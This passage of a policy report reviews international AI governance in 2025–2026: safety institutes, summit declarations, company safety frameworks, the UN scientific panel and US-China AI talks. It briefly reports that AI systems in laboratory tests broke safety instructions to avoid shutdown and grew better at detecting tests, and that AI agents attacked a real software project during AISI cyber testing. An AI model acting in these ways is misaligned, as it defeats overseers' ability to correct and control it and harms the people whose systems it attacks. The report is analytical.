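AISI's cyber work grew quickly too. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had completed an easier exercise, on a small, weakly defended network, until that April. The researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the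 start. The result therefore shows what the models are capable of, not what an ordinary customer could do with them.

### Testing by permission

AISI can do this work only while companies let it, because it has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would require legislation.

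The arrangement failed briefly in the autumn of 2026 because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

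The administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the first press report, on 24 September, and the Telegraph's, on 11 October, so AISI may have lacked access to some models for longer.

The gap was short, and the cyber results published in December show that AISI could again study OpenAI's newest models. But the episode showed how much Britain's testing depends on decisions in Washington. Although the British government could pay for the staff, write the remit and build the tests, a request from the US government was enough to interrupt the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of AISI, concluded that it should develop work that does not rely on early access, such as setting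 requirements for British testing firms and researching how to trace what AI agents do.

### The American institute and the network

The United States also kept its institute but in June 2025 renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said it would focus on "demonstrable" risks, which Rachovitsa took to mean that they considered most non-security risks hypothetical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, its parent agency, told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

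CAISI continued to test models, and in the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The White House's dispute with Britain a year later is further evidence that Washington was still interested in testing. The official who spoke to Politico described American review before foreign access as the policy for "every new frontier model". But the White House was treating access to the evidence as something for the United States to control, whereas the Bletchley signatories had described a risk for governments to study together.

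Cooperation among the institutes weakened more than the institutes themselves did. Several governments, not including China's, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 to share resources and test models jointly. Rachovitsa reports that the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the network in 2025 and that the other members rejected it. The United States stayed away from the second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. The director of South Korea's institute said of the new American and British policies that "safety risks don’t suddenly disappear".

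In December 2025 the members gave in and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change removed the word "safety", as the two governments had wanted, and kept the network in existence. Scientists can compare test methods under either name. The American absences mattered more for diplomacy, because most of the leading developers are American and the joint exercises were the part of the network's work that governments had to do together.

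### The scientific report and its sponsors

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing the Bletchley signatories have to a surviving joint project. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has chaired both full editions. The advisory panel for the first, published in January 2025, included representatives of thirty countries, among them the United States, Britain and China, and of the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. That edition covered loss of control as well as malicious use, bias, and effects on jobs and the environment.

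The second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that the United States had not backed it, but the rest of the coalition remained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, still including China, and the same three international bodies as having nominated panel members. The experts also strengthened their warning, finding that AI was improving faster than many of them had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods of managing those risks were improving but still insufficient.

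Backing the report commits a country to less than signing a declaration does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits the panel's role to technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. More than 100 independent experts had full discretion over the text. China's place on the panel is therefore evidence that Beijing wanted to take part in the scientific discussion, but it does not commit Beijing to accepting the findings. By withdrawing, the United States gave up only an advisory seat, but it also left the one project from Bletchley in which American and Chinese nominees still worked on the same document.

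### Whether the companies kept their word

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. According to Brookings, each company would state how it measured severe risks and at what threshold it considered them intolerable, and would not deploy a model that crossed that threshold. The pledge was less specific than earlier voluntary codes on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but those codes included no such promise on thresholds. Signatories from outside the West included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Brookings suggested that Beijing might be using Zhipu to test a commitment it would not make itself.

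Most of the companies complied, roughly on time. In March 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of them were from the original Seoul group of 16, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The ten also included xAI, which had published only a draft. The six Seoul companies not on the list were Mistral, IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

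Mistral's absence was the most embarrassing, since the deadline was a summit in Paris, where it is based. In July 2025 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and show it to regulators. That is arguably a firmer obligation than the one it had missed, though Mistral does not have to publish the whole document. The total seems to have changed little afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

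Ten of the 16 companies published a plan as promised, including the developers of the strongest models, which is a respectable record for a voluntary pledge. Publishing a plan is the easy part, though. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk under its own framework, and AISI said that its December results supported that rating. A government body had thus checked a company's judgement about a dangerous capability, much as the Seoul ministers had hoped. But OpenAI had written the threshold, it decided which safeguards were sufficient for release, and AISI could run the test only because OpenAI had agreed.

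## Whether governments came back to frontier risk after Paris

Governments came back to frontier risk in 2026, but mostly at home or through bilateral agreements, and hardly at all through the summits. The text from the New Delhi summit in February contained even less about danger than the Paris statement. But by the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House had obtained safety promises from leading American companies.

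Only another agreement between governments can match the Bletchley Declaration as diplomacy. A president's order to his own agencies, a company's pledge or a report by independent scientists may show that influential people are worried, but not that governments agree with one another.

### New Delhi and Geneva

The AI Impact Summit (2026) published the New Delhi declaration with a list of the governments that endorsed it. The declaration's seven themes range from skills and energy efficiency to economic growth. CEPA's *AI Summitry* points out that the words "risk" and "safety" never appear in it. The closest passage to the Bletchley warning is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments call it important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects" and list remedies that include voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times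 and doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The list has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. It includes the United States, China, Britain and Russia, and 26 of the 28 countries from Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. The declaration is therefore an agreement between states, and the first summit text since Bletchley with both American and Chinese support. But it does not mention harm of any kind, though nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 endorsed it.

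The United States gave up little by supporting the text, which places no demands on anyone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Time. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) inferred that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures, a position consistent with supporting such a text. Time also reported that China was all but absent because the meeting fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

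In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says that people discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects did not reach the official outcome. Separately, leading AI companies pledged at the summit to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Neither pledge concerns severe risk, so they are not a successor to the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

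Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" has returned, but it refers to how people use AI rather than how companies build the most capable models. The Swiss government says its framework leaves room for new developments, so frontier risk could still be added to the agenda.

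Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the Geneva summit, has given little sign of wanting frontier risk on its agenda. In July he favoured international governance of AI only if it was "minimal" (SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). When he spoke for about forty countries that month, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). The government has at least promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)), a sensible precaution after two summits that reporters compared to trade fairs.

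### The United Nations

The UN produced the plainest warning of 2026 from any international body, but scientists wrote it. In 2025 the General Assembly had created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states could discuss the panel's findings. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes this omission as a sign that international efforts were diverging.

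The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found that AI was improving faster than methods for managing its risks, that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the leading systems were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them.

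The report does not bind or represent any government, though. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the report disclaims any official UN view. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel has two American and two Chinese members, so scientists from both countries are writing about frontier risk together again after Washington withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report, but this time neither government has to endorse what they write.

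Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues say that all 193 UN members took part, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives 163 national delegations. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of four themes, but the co-chairs' summary focuses on closing the divide between countries, building capacity, and protecting human rights and children. An American adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador spoke about bridging AI divides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

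The consultations before the meeting are probably better evidence of what governments wanted than the speeches. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) noted that advanced chips and computing power are concentrated in the United States and China, and a government with little access to frontier AI has more reason to ask for access than for restraint. The governments' ranking suggests that a wider forum will tend to move away from the Bletchley agenda, even without American pressure.

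A second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, but the Dialogue has no mandate beyond that. The panel has a three-year remit.

### Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a new Bletchley came from talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met three times in 2026. Before the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI belonged on the agenda because models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It said that Chinese models would probably catch up soon, and that people could misuse a model from either country to cause "catastrophic harm anywhere".

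The Beijing meeting produced very little. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and might work together on them, but they signed nothing (The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*). China then announced a bilateral AI dialogue without giving a date. Washington had published nothing similar when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

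The United States and China got further in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. The official name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks will focus on superintelligence. Nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Still, both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). Bletchley had produced no agreement between these two countries on a practical step like this.

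Trump and Xi remained far apart at the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it is a weak source and does not specify them. It also reported that Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting.

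The United States and China were also each building their own group of partners. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure chip and mineral supplies, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country joined, and some participants in a Brookings discussion said it was more about optics than clear commitments. Both are agreements between states, but neither includes both the United States and China. China's has slightly more to do with frontier risk, because the chair's statement at that month's Shanghai conference backed the new organisation and also called for countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models (MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026)).

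The strongest Chinese language came in November from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is neither a law nor a promise to another country, but it would be odd for the party's main journal to print such a warning if the leadership considered the subject foolish.

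### Orders and pledges in the United States

At home, the Trump administration moved towards testing while refusing to call it regulation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and doesn't specify what officials should test for. It puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gives the agency that houses CAISI only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues also mention a government hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which suggests that the arrangement was not entirely voluntary. The order responds more to concerns about national security than to concerns about loss of control.

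On 29 September, three days after the announcement about the Chinese channel, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

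The accord is a set of company pledges to one government. Outside auditors would improve on the Seoul pledge, which left companies to judge themselves, but how much depends on what the auditors may see and whether they can publish it. Since no other government is party to the accord, Washington could drop it without breaking a commitment to anyone abroad.

### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast from 2025 | Verdict by December 2026 |
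|---|---|
| The consensus on AI will be quite different in 2026 (Wildeford) | Partly borne out |
| India will by default repeat the mistakes of Paris (Wildeford) | Borne out |
| A major security incident may revive concern (Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Partly borne out |
| Washington will accept a narrow focus on security more easily (Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Partly borne out |
| Britain and the EU could form a bloc on AI risk (Campos and Touzet) | Not borne out |
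| Paris is a chance to marginalise existential risk for good (MacCarthy) | Not borne out |
| Governments may lack the institutions and time to respond to serious threats (Kraus) | Partly borne out |

Governments did pay more attention to the dangers of frontier AI, but the change came late in the year and unevenly. In February, the New Delhi declaration continued what Paris had begun. In June, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of frontier AI companies and discussed sharing information about incidents, yet their texts left out the reporting scheme for the group's 2023 code of conduct, according to Tanner and colleagues. The change in Washington, Beijing and London came mainly in the autumn, and governments had not reached a new consensus about what to do.

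The forecast about an incident is harder to judge. In July, AI agents attacked a real software project during AISI's tests, and two months later the American and Chinese governments announced their incident channel. That order fits the forecast, but the two governments had begun talking in May, when the argument for talks rested on what new models could do rather than on damage they had done. No AI incident in 2026 was on the scale that Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have had in mind.

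Ó hÉigeartaigh's other expectation, that Washington would accept narrow cooperation on security, came true, but not in the order he had wanted, which was Britain first and China later. In the last week of September, Washington agreed to the channel with China just as the press was reporting that it had asked companies to keep new models from AISI. It had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is very broad, and this counts against the idea that it wanted only narrow agreements. The common feature of the two agreements is that neither put American companies under foreign rules.

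There is no sign of a joint British and European arrangement on AI risk. Over the summer, the EU deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Britain and the EU are both in one new group, Pax Silica, but Washington leads it and it deals mostly with supply chains.

MacCarthy's hope that existential risk would cease to be an official subject looks furthest from what happened. The Straits Times reported that after the AISI directors' letter in November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly repeated their warning about loss of control and called for global action. Counting the Qiushi essay, the subject had reached the top or near the top of two governments.

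Kraus's warning about improvised national measures fits the American executive order and the accord quite well, since officials wrote both in a year when the models' abilities were already alarming them. He was too pessimistic about the institutes, which were there to do the testing.

### Whether it takes a crisis

In March 2026, before most of this had happened, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress might have to wait for a disaster. They thought the main powers' interests were too far apart for better summits to help. The United States had no incentive to bind its own industry, and China could not accept outside inspections of its models. Their precedents were the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial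 crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. In each case experts had long understood the risk, and politicians acted once the damage from ignoring it had become too great.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to be ready for a crisis, though they do not hope for one. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, give the safety institutes formal duties in an emergency, and set up back-channels like the Cold War "red phones". They cite COVID-19 as a warning, because governments faced a crisis and still responded separately.

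Events over the following nine months support about half of this argument. Washington and Beijing agreed to something close to a hotline without a disaster first, so not every kind of cooperation requires a crisis. No binding agreement followed, as the paper predicted for a world without a crisis.

The sequence of events can't establish that frightening models brought governments back, because too much changed at once. Between April and September, the models became much better at hacking and AISI had its incident, but Trump and Xi were also trying to preserve a trade truce. The AI channel was one item in a package that included a new Board of Trade, and two leaders looking for things to agree on might have chosen AI even if the models had not improved.

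Evidence about motives would help more than dates, and there is some for Bessent. He had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale, and he later concentrated on creating the channel in the talks before the September summit. This suggests that fear of cyberattacks played a part. We can't infer from it why Xi agreed, and we can infer very little about whether either leader was thinking about loss of control.

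Chatham House's December article, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), focuses instead on Britain's scheduled presidency of the G20. The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes the United States, China and the EU. As chair, Britain could put frontier risk on the agenda, as it did at Bletchley. It would face the same objections from Washington that Wilkinson and colleagues described in March, and the next government to take the chair could drop the subject, as France did.
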